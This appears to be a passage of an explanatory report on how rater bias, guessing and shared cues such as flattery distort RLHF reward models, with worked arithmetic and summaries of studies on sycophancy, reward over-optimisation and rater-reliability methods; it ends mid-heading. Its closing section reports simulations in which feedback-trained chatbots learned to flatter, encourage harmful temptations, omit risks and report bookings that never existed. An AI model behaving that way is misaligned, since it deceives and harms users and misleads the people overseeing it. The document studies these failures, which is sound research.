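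The raters were still trying: readers used the full three minutes with both the earlier and the later model, and the students spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had become harder to judge. The earlier model's arguments for wrong options often contradicted themselves, whereas the later model's were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The later model's faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, which the programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a student wrote.

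The experiment used small models of about 7 billion parameters that are now long out of date. The time limit was also severe. An adult might read 750 words in three minutes, but the passages ran to several thousand, so readers had to rely on the model's argument. The programming reward was designed to imitate hurried checking, so that result is less surprising than the one based on ordinary Arena votes.

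Wen and colleagues also trained models to match the answer key. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. The trouble therefore came from rewarding what weak raters accept, not from further training itself. All the evaluators were fairly skilled, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a child or a hurried user would do.

### Blind votes on newer chatbots

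Large collections of votes show which cues go with winning among more recent models. Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, lets people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes, from data published in July 2026. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a term for each chatbot and terms for features of the text. The feature terms estimate c, averaged over all voters.

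Three features stood out in the full model, which covered 127,000 votes. Each figure below is for an answer that exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on that feature. The last column applies the change in odds to two otherwise evenly matched chatbots.

| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
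| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small on any one vote, but a ranking adds up thousands of votes. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone dropped one large model from the French company Mistral from 3rd to 24th.

The voters were not necessarily fooled. Bold text can help a reader find the main point, and a longer answer may be more complete. If style only biased the votes, removing its effect should have brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no good evidence that it did. Readers can notice varied vocabulary only by reading, so the votes probably reflect more than a glance at the layout. The features also tend to occur together, so their separate effects are uncertain. The estimate for bold text was 27% on its own and shrank as the researchers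 added other features.

Citations give a clearer case, because someone can check whether the source supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025 on answers from chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more sources. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it. Users favored answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29 in the voting model) and, almost as strongly, answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted their claims had no detectable effect on votes.

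Irrelevant sources correlated with an answer's winning almost as strongly as relevant ones. The simplest explanation is that few voters opened the links, though the data can't prove it. Answers with many citations may also have been better in ways nobody measured, and the model that checked the sources could have misclassified some.

The voters did show some judgement. Answer length affected their votes about half as much when they had asked for a simple fact. They also tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia, and when the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found cited articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a query about recent events. In a check of 100 votes, three experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The users weren't necessarily wrong in the other 32%, since only the person who asked knows what they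 wanted.

The strongest evidence in the voters' favour comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026). They analysed 128,317 English-language votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and had a language model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. With style taken into account, accuracy was the attribute users valued most, though its importance varied with the question and differed widely between users.

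This counts against the idea that people vote on looks alone, but the method leaves room for doubt. The researchers assumed that lower accuracy never makes an answer more attractive, so their model could represent users who place no weight on accuracy but not users who prefer less accurate answers. The AI judge may also respond to some of the same surface features as the voters. A second, stronger judge put the answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high accuracy) about 81% of the time, which is reassuring only if the two judges don't share the same biases.

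The votes also date from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025, and Fradkin and colleagues note that chatbots have improved a great deal since. Even then, 40% of answers scored a perfect 10. When two answers are equally accurate, users can choose between them only on other qualities. As chatbots make fewer and subtler mistakes, votes will probably contain less information about accuracy, even if users care about it just as much.

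### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery is a harder cue to resist than formatting, because it concerns the rater. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel based on a Reddit forum post, where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to respond in one of these two ways.

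In all three experiments, people who received the endorsing replies rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, a gap of half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. In the first and third, they also trusted the adviser more and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions.

The same replies left people 25% to 62% more convinced they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

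In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated advice higher when they thought a person had written it, but the endorsement swayed both groups' views of the quarrel equally. Many described the endorsing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have mistaken the flattery for accuracy, so asking raters whether a reply was balanced wouldn't reliably reveal the flattery.

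The experiments differ in how strongly they show bad judgement. In the imagined quarrels, the standard for who was right was a Reddit forum's verdict, although a smaller comparison with paid raters gave similar results. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so the chatbot may have been right to endorse some of the people. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral wording as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come as much from disliking criticism as from liking praise. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so the results don't show which kind people would choose if they saw both.

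A person in a quarrel also knows only one side of it. They won't learn the other person's account by taking more time or care, and the chatbot hasn't heard it either.

### When experts disagree

Hiring experts should fix a lack of knowledge, but it works less well when the experts disagree about what makes a good answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. They asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI.

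The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(replies) is the variance between replies, V(raters) is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) is the remaining variance, including opposite reactions to the same reply. If the raters always gave identical scores, the ICC would be 1. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

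All eight factors fell below that line, with active listening the highest at 0.295. The factor about boundaries and disclaimers was the lowest at 0.087, which means that less than 9% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between the replies.

The usual remedy is to average several raters. If one rater's scores have an ICC of ρ, the average of k raters has an ICC of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

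For three raters and ρ = 0.087, this gives 0.22, still well below 0.40. It would take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent under the same convention.

Even averaging the scores of 32 psychiatrists might not produce a meaningful score, because averaging helps only if they share a standard and their differences are errors in applying it. Interviews suggested that these three didn't share one. One gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Almost every reply failed that standard, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4.

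Those two scores average 3, which reflects neither the view that the reply broke a basic rule nor the view that it did nearly everything right. A model trained to earn a high average might add half-hearted disclaimers that neither psychiatrist would want.

The ICC can exaggerate this kind of conflict. It counts differences in strictness as disagreement, although a rater's strictness cancels out when they compare two replies. It also falls when the replies hardly differ by a rater's standard. The strict psychiatrist may have applied one clear rule consistently and found that almost no reply met it. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so we can't tell from the study how consistent each one was.

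Jafari and colleagues found a worrying pattern: three psychiatrists disagreed more about replies where a mistake could lead to a death. Their scores typically lay 0.60 points from their average on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on replies about attention-deficit disorder. Three American-trained psychiatrists don't represent the whole profession, and Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

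The raters also couldn't know from their training who would read the reply or what would happen next. One rater said a reassuring message may feel supportive today but delay treatment for years. A second said the same words could suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater was probably picturing a different person.

### Comparing ratings with results

Medicine allows some check on whether people without training can recognise good work. In *Health-care quality and information failure*, Evans and Welander Tärneberg (2018) found that the Nigerian patients' satisfaction was associated with the staff's skill at diagnosis, but not with the state of the building or with prescriptions. This suggests that the patients could judge quality to some extent, even though they agreed with almost every positive statement about their clinics.

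This is nearly the reverse of the pattern with citations. The patients' ratings followed a part of their care that is hard to see, rather than the more visible things that might have impressed them. In the rater model, they have a high *a* but a β above zero, so they are generous raters more than weak ones.

The patients may have had more evidence of quality than a chatbot user does. They could watch how carefully a health worker questioned and examined them, and some had probably visited the clinic before and seen whether the treatment worked. But the survey shows only an association, and good diagnosticians may also be kinder or better organised. The finding also doesn't show that satisfied patients got well, because skill at diagnosis doesn't guarantee recovery. Evans and Welander Tärneberg conclude that other measures of quality remain crucial.

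Teaching offers another way to check whether raters can judge quality, because students both rate their lecturers and sit exams. For a fair comparison, researchers have to assign students to lecturers at random, or keen students could produce both the high marks and the warm ratings. Someone other than the lecturer also has to set and mark the exam, since students may give higher ratings to lecturers who mark generously. The students' results in their next course would show whether the learning lasted.

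The same design would work for a homework chatbot. A developer could randomly give some pupils full solutions and others hints, collect their ratings, and test everyone a week later without the chatbot. If pupils preferred the full solutions but learned more from the hints, training on their ratings would make the chatbot worse at teaching. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that, in advice about quarrels, the replies that people rated higher led to fewer apologies.

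### What lay users can judge

A rating is useful evidence of a quality if the rater has the information needed to recognise that quality when they rate. Users can often judge better than any expert whether a reply answered the question they had in mind and whether they could follow it. To judge other qualities, they need information that a chat window doesn't supply.

| Quality of the reply | What the rater needs | When an ordinary user can judge it |
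|---|---|---|
| Answers the question the user meant | The user's own intention | At once |
| Is clear, and has a suitable length and tone | The user's own reaction | At once |
| Gives instructions that work | The result of trying them | Afterwards, if failure is obvious, as with a phone setting |
| Cites sources that support it | The contents of the sources | After opening them |
| Is factually accurate | Knowledge of the subject | On familiar subjects |
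| Leaves out nothing important | Knowledge of what a full answer contains | On familiar subjects, and less reliably |
| Treats both sides of a quarrel fairly | The other person's account | Seldom |
| Does good in the long run | Months or years of follow-up | Not at the time of rating |

Whether a rater can judge an answer depends partly on the question and partly on the person, so a developer can't solve the problem by sorting users into experts and amateurs. The comics expert could catch an invented title but might have accepted the false figure about deaths in pregnancy. People also learn from experience only when they can notice their mistakes, and nitrate has no colour, taste or smell.

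## How rating errors enter a reward model

Raters may approve the nitrate answer because they are generous, because they are guessing, or because they are swayed by polish. Each of these errors distorts what a reward model learns in a different way. In the rater model from the opening section, the log-odds of approval are a + βq + cx, where a is the rater's readiness to approve, β is the rater's discrimination, q is the answer's quality, and c is the weight the rater gives to a cue x, such as flattery.

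### Generous raters

When one user compares two answers, their readiness to approve applies to both and cancels out. Absolute ratings still include it, so a worse answer can get a higher average rating if generous users see it more often.

Suppose a developer tries two styles of answer. Critical users approve of style A 60% of the time and style B 50% of the time, while uncritical users approve of both 95% of the time. The developer puts style A in an app for engineers, where 20% of users are uncritical, and style B in a general app, where 60% are. The approval rates will be

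A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

B: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 95% = 77%

Style B wins by 10 points, although no group of users prefers it. Collecting more ratings would only measure this misleading gap more precisely.

If the developer instead shows both styles to random users of the general app, A scores 81% and B 77%. The order is now right, but the gap has shrunk from the 10 points seen among critical users to 4. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap is proportional to

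[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the approval rates. This comes to 49 for critical users alone and 207 for the mixed group, about 4.2 times as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 385 ratings per style from critical users, or about 1,620 from the mixed group.

Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem only if the same person judges both answers. The problem returns if a developer builds pairs from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, matching an answer that one user liked with an answer that another disliked, because the liked answer may just have been rated by a more easily pleased user.

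An advantage of absolute ratings is that someone who sees two bad answers can call both bad. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use such ratings to train simulated robots. Their method takes one example of behaviour from each rating class ("bad", "neutral", "good"), ranks the examples by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model until its ranking matches the ratings. They prove that the method finds every reward function consistent with the ratings and no others, but the proof assumes that everything rated "good" is better than everything rated "neutral". A consistently generous person needn't violate this assumption, because their generosity doesn't change the order of their ratings. Pooling ratings from generous and strict people can violate it, because what one person rates "good" may be worse than what another rates "neutral".

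### Raters who choose at random

A rater with β near zero and no attraction to any cue is in effect tossing a coin. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 70% of the time and a fraction f of all raters guess. The better answer then receives

0.7(1 − f) + 0.5f

of the votes. If half the raters guess, that is 60%, and it stays above 50% unless everyone guesses. Guessing shrinks the lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − f, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − f)² times as many comparisons, or four times as many when half the raters guess.

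Guessing also moves the Bradley–Terry scores closer together. If it lowers the share of raters who prefer the better answer from 70% to 60%, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Training balances reward against a penalty, weighted by τ, for drifting from the original model, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling τ, and the language model improves less. Guessing does more harm when it is uneven across subjects. If raters can judge recipes but guess about chemistry, the reward model will barely distinguish right from wrong chemistry answers, and even a weak cue could decide which one scores higher.

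Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when faulty rewards merely slow training and when they reverse it. They studied tasks where each answer is right or wrong and earns a reward of 1 or 0, sometimes by mistake. The deciding quantity is

J = P(reward | right answer) − P(reward | wrong answer)

In their equations, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero whenever J is positive, however small, and grows until wrong answers dominate whenever J is negative. Experiments with a small model writing Python, in which the researchers added artificial errors to the rewards, matched this prediction.

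For polished answers, the careful rater in the opening section's table has a J of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, the acquiescent rater has a J of 0.99 − 0.73 = 0.26, and the rater who can't judge has a J of zero. By this measure, training on the acquiescent rater's thumbs-ups would be slower than training on the careful rater's, but would still move the model in the right direction.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learn mathematics almost as well from answer keys that are entirely wrong. They rechecked one of these keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Once they removed those, training on the wrong key gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on a clean one. They also checked 600 examples from a widely used collection of database questions and corrected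 the 372 in which human annotators had made mistakes. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

These results are compatible with Rad's equations because the errors differ in kind. Rad's errors are random, so right answers to every question still earn higher rewards on average. A mistake in an answer key is fixed, so a right answer to that question is marked wrong every time, and J is negative for that question even if it is positive overall. Raters who share a false belief about boiling water make errors more like those in a faulty key. Inconsistent raters may also be biased in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with ratings of harm. Neither paper used human preference ratings as rewards, so the amount of damage could be quite different for a chatbot trained on them.

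### A cue that many raters share

Now suppose a plain correct answer competes with a flattering wrong one. Ordinary raters pick the flattering answer 30% of the time and deferential raters 90%. If a share d of the raters is deferential, the flattering answer receives

0.3(1 − d) + 0.9d = 0.3 + 0.6d

of the votes, which exceeds one half once d is above one third.

| Deferential raters | Votes for the worse answer | Chance it wins a majority of 101 votes | Chance it wins a majority of 1,001 votes |
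|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 42% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 54% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When 40% of raters are deferential, most raters are ordinary and usually choose the better answer. The worse answer still wins because deferential raters choose it more consistently than ordinary raters choose the better one, and collecting more votes makes that result more certain.

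The Bradley–Terry model has no separate place for the cue. If all raters have the same β and c, the score that fits their choices best is

r = βq + cx

plus any constant. A reward model with this score predicts the raters perfectly, so checking it against choices held back from training wouldn't reveal a fault. The fault is that the developer wanted a measure of q.

### When a majority can be trusted

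The idea that many imperfect judges can produce a reliable verdict goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: an odd number of voters choose between two options, each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and they vote independently. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

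The same arithmetic applies in reverse when the average voter is more likely to be wrong, which is why the worse answer almost always wins in the bottom row of the table. Those votes are independent, since knowing how one randomly chosen rater voted doesn't help predict the next vote, but the raters don't meet the competence condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also distinguishes between a lean that raters share, which survives averaging even when they vote independently, and correlation between raters, which reduces the number of effectively separate votes.

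Raters' votes are not independent when something about a question affects everyone who judges it. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on four fifths of questions, but only 40% of the time on the other fifth, where a polished mistake fools most of them. A large crowd will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the questions with polished mistakes wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. The average rater is right 68% of the time, and if votes were independent across all questions, a majority of 101 such raters would almost never be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which the typical voter is more likely wrong than right.

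A related formula estimates how many independent votes a correlated group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. With γ = 0.1, even a million voters are worth no more than ten.

Recent measurements of correlated errors come mainly from panels of AI models. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on trading calls had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about two independent votes. Human raters may well be more varied than these models, but researchers would need to measure the correlation for each group and kind of question.

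### How training magnifies a small bias

A 54% majority for a flattering answer sounds like a mild bias. It corresponds to a score gap of only ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16. But the final stage of training can turn a small gap into a near-certain behaviour. If training fully optimises the usual objective, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(r / τ)

so the odds of one answer over another are multiplied by the exponential of their score gap divided by τ. Suppose the original model gives the flattering wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one 90% of the time.

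| Penalty for drifting (τ) | Flattering answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 99.7% |

The raters' opinion is the same in every row. The same mechanism makes training useful when the small majority favours the correct answer. It would not make the flattering answer more common if the original model never gave it, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero.

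Real models can also write answers that no rater has seen. Suppose the learned score is q + 0.2x, where q is quality, from −1 to 1, and x is the number of compliments. The answers people rated had between 0 and 2 compliments, so quality could change the score by 2 points and compliments by only 0.4, and a high score usually meant a good answer. But 15 compliments add 3 points, so a wrong answer (q = −1) with 15 compliments scores 2, while a correct answer (q = 1) with none scores 1. People would probably find the wrong answer grotesque, but the reward model has no ratings of anything like it.

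Optimisation tends to find outputs that have the cues raters reward without the quality, because adding compliments or length is easy, while improving an answer's quality is often hard and has a limit. Liu and colleagues describe the general problem as one of selection, in which the harm depends on the reward model's error on the outputs that training chooses. That error can be large even if the average error is small. If a reward model scores 100 equally good answers with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. Random rating errors therefore also do some harm, because they make the reward model less precise.

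Researchers call the resulting decline reward over-optimisation. In 2022 Gao and colleagues showed that optimising against an imperfect reward model can make true performance worse, and derived scaling laws for the effect. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found related declines in direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Over-optimisation also occurred in a real product, when engagement with the twelfth version of Meta's chat model fell despite its high predicted win rate.

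Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, connected this mechanism to raters who favour agreement. They compared replies that agree with a user's false statement to replies that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing replies exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing reply are positive.

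An agreeing reply can win most of its comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose raters compare it with ten different corrections. It gets 55% of the vote against each of nine, but only 5% against the tenth, which nearly every rater recognises as excellent. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11, so the reward favours correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's error above a correction. They added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions, where X was wrong. For each prompt, they produced 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The test doesn't show that biased raters caused those higher scores, since a reward model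 can also fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then increased the optimisation pressure by having a language model write N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. On prompts where agreement had the higher average score, the share of agreeing replies rose with N, and on the other prompts it fell. This kind of selection depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring replies. With N = 16, a reply at the 99th percentile of scores is about 14 times as likely to appear as without selection, while a reply at the median almost never appears. A few flattering replies with very high scores could therefore affect the result more than the average score does.

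Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because someone with a misconception will prefer the reply that shares it. They did not test this conjecture, but it would apply to thumbs-up ratings in chat apps, where users rate replies to their own prompts.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief. In the example with the 54% majority, a λ of 0.16 would cancel the reward gap and keep the flattering answer at its original 10%. To apply the penalty, the developer must know which prompts contain false beliefs and be able to detect agreement reliably. Training may still produce replies that agree in ways the detector misses, for example through selective framing.

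### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Other corrections try to work out from the ratings themselves whom to trust. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater a separate β in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

A rater's β is 1 if they are ideal, 0 if they choose at random, and −1 if they deliberately pick the worse option. The algorithm alternates between estimating the scores from the current βs and estimating the βs from the current scores, so raters who often contradict the emerging ranking lose influence.

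Researchers tested a method that estimates rater reliability on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 people about which of two faces was older, where the true ages were known. It did barely better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, ordering 79.2% of pairs correctly against 79.0%. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed easy pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad raters until they made up 44% of the total, the methods that estimate reliability held up much better than the ordinary model. The added raters clicked at random, always chose the same side, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. None of them imitated a large group with a shared and plausible taste, such as a liking for flattery.

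The developer can't tell from raters' choices alone which end of the score scale means better, because reversing the sign of every score and every rater's reliability parameter β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The developer therefore has to assume that raters are, on balance, better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published the oldest widely used method of this kind in 1979. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to preferences, with raters voting that A is better, that B is better, or that they tie. The method needs several raters per pair.

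1. Make an initial guess at the true verdict on each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each vote when A is truly better, when B is, and when the answers tie. These nine probabilities form the rater's confusion matrix. Also estimate how common each true verdict is.
3. For each pair, recalculate the probability of each true verdict. Multiply how common that verdict is by the probability, from the confusion matrices, that each rater would vote as they did. Then scale the three results to add up to 1.
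4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. With ties left out and A and B equally likely to be better beforehand, these votes have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is. The method gives a probability of 0.144 / 0.180 = 80% that B is better, so the more reliable rater outweighs the other two. A confusion matrix can also capture a rater's habits, such as calling too many pairs a tie.

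Huang and colleagues tried this on two public collections of ratings. The share of pairs judged to be ties rose from about 12% to 29% in one and 32% in the other, and they left those pairs out of training. They also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. Before a final rescaling, a pair gets a weight of 1 if five equally reliable raters agree and 0.03 if they split 3–2.

The resulting models usually did better on automatic benchmarks, though in a few cases the correction made results slightly worse. For a version of Llama 3 trained with direct preference optimisation, the win rate on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The reliability scores also depend on having enough data, since the lowest scores belonged mostly to people who had rated very few pairs.

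### When the majority shares the fault

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, among items with the same true verdict, raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose three deferential raters and two careful ones judge 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, the better answer is also the more flattering, and all five raters choose it. In the other 40, the worse answer is more flattering, so the deferential raters choose it while the careful raters choose the better one.

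| Rater | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three deferential raters | 60% | 100% |
| Each of the two careful raters | 100% | 60% |

The method starts from the majority vote, which always matches the deferential raters, so it scores them as perfect. Later rounds don't correct this because the false account fits the data better. Treating the flattering answers as right implies 80 mistakes, 40 from each of two raters, while the truth implies 120, 40 from each of three. Weighting by agreement makes things even worse if everyone likes flattery, because a flattering wrong answer with unanimous support gets the greatest weight.

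Some methods add explicit terms for cues. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, from 2019, which can account for features such as an item's position on the screen, and BARP, from 2024, which estimates each rater's bias towards particular groups of items. The developer has to name the cue and decide that it is irrelevant, which is easy for screen position and hard for bold text or length. These methods also work best when raters differ. If every rater gives flattering answers an extra 0.5 points, the votes are equally consistent with those answers being 0.5 points better.

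Noise-robust training starts from a different assumption, that some recorded choices are accidentally reversed. If this happens with probability ε, and p is the true share of people who prefer an answer, the recorded share is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Correcting for an assumed label-flip rate of ε = 0.2 raises a recorded 62% to 70%, which reverses the pull toward 50% that guessing causes. But if deferential raters have given a flattering wrong answer 54% of the vote, the same correction raises it to 57%. The correction always moves the result further from 50%, in the direction the raters already lean.

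Such corrections also need a good estimate of ε, and they assume that errors are equally likely on every question. Zhu and Kang tested related corrections for tasks with answer keys and found no significant benefit. When half the answers in the key were wrong, the best method did about as well as ordinary training but more than 3% worse than training on clean data.

Liu and colleagues review several other approaches. A developer can average several reward models, or lower an answer's score when the estimate is uncertain. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models, but models trained on the same ratings will all learn to give flattery high scores, and may do so with little uncertainty. "Doubly robust" training gives sound results if either the model of people's preferences or the model of the original language model's behaviour is correct. It can more reliably recover what raters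 prefer, but this doesn't help if their preferences are the problem.

### Questions with known answers

A developer needs information from outside the ratings to separate a shared bias from real quality. One source is an experiment that changes the cue but not the answer, as Dell and colleagues did in Bangalore by claiming one of two videos as their own. Another is a set of test items with known answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI judges, uses trusted answers to measure how often judges err together.

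Test items catch only the faults they are designed for. The face-age collection screened workers with pairs that had a large age gap, which exposes random clicking but not a subtle bias. A test for deference needs items in which the cue raters may defer to, such as a warm tone, conflicts with quality. One item could pair a curt, correct statement that boiling water concentrates nitrate with a warm, polished, false claim that boiling removes it.

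With the rates used earlier, ordinary raters choose the flattering wrong answer 30% of the time and deferential raters 90%. If a developer gives everyone five such items and flags those who fail at least four, it will flag 92% of deferential raters and 3% of ordinary ones. This assumes that the items are equally hard and people don't recognise them as tests. Someone may also fail because they don't know chemistry, not because they defer to flattery, so the items should cover several subjects and include some where neither answer is flattering.

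Test items are hard to use with people chatting on their own, since the company doesn't choose their questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing such users one reply from a strong model and one from a weaker model. Suppose fully attentive users prefer the strong model's reply with probability μ. The chance that a particular user chooses it is then

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random choices to 1. If μ is 0.8, someone who chooses the strong model 65% of the time has an η of 0.5. The developer has to know μ from another source, because a user who chooses the strong model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or mostly guessing with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate it.

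In a simulation of 400 users making 50 choices each, keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 63% to 67% in one set-up. Filtering didn't help when the two models were equally good, because attentive and inattentive users looked the same.

The simulated users either judged well or chose at random, so the experiment didn't include people who rely on a cue such as polish. If the strong model also writes longer and more polished replies, someone who always picks the polished one will look attentive. A careful user will also look careless if their questions suit the weaker model. Fifty choices leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for each person, and many people will never rate that many replies.

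Items with known answers can test raters, but they are easiest to write for facts and calculations, where a developer could often check the model's answers directly. Advice and conversation depend most on human ratings, and items for them are the hardest to write. A developer can still plant a falsehood in a reply, but a rater who catches it may not be able to recognise good advice.

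## What models learn from uncritical approval

When a model gives everyone the same answers, training rewards flattery only if enough raters favor it. In the earlier example with deferential raters, more than a third of raters had to do so. But a chatbot can adapt its answers to what each user writes, so training could make it flatter only the few users who reward flattery.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this result in a simulation by training chatbots on users' ratings in four settings.

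| Setting | The user's situation | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to gambling, theft, drugs or another temptation | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the failure | To report a booking that didn't exist, or to talk the user out of booking |
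| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree, even with extreme views |

### How the simulation worked

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Language models also played the users. In most settings the user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers first asked for an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but models followed that instruction badly, so the researchers instead counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.

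Training used repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of replies. In each round, the chatbot held 160 conversations. KTO then made replies like those in the 10 best conversations more likely and replies like those in the 10 worst less likely, and the updated chatbot started the next round.

The chatbot was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well at first in nearly every setting. Within a few rounds it began giving harmful replies, which grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

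### Two users in a hundred
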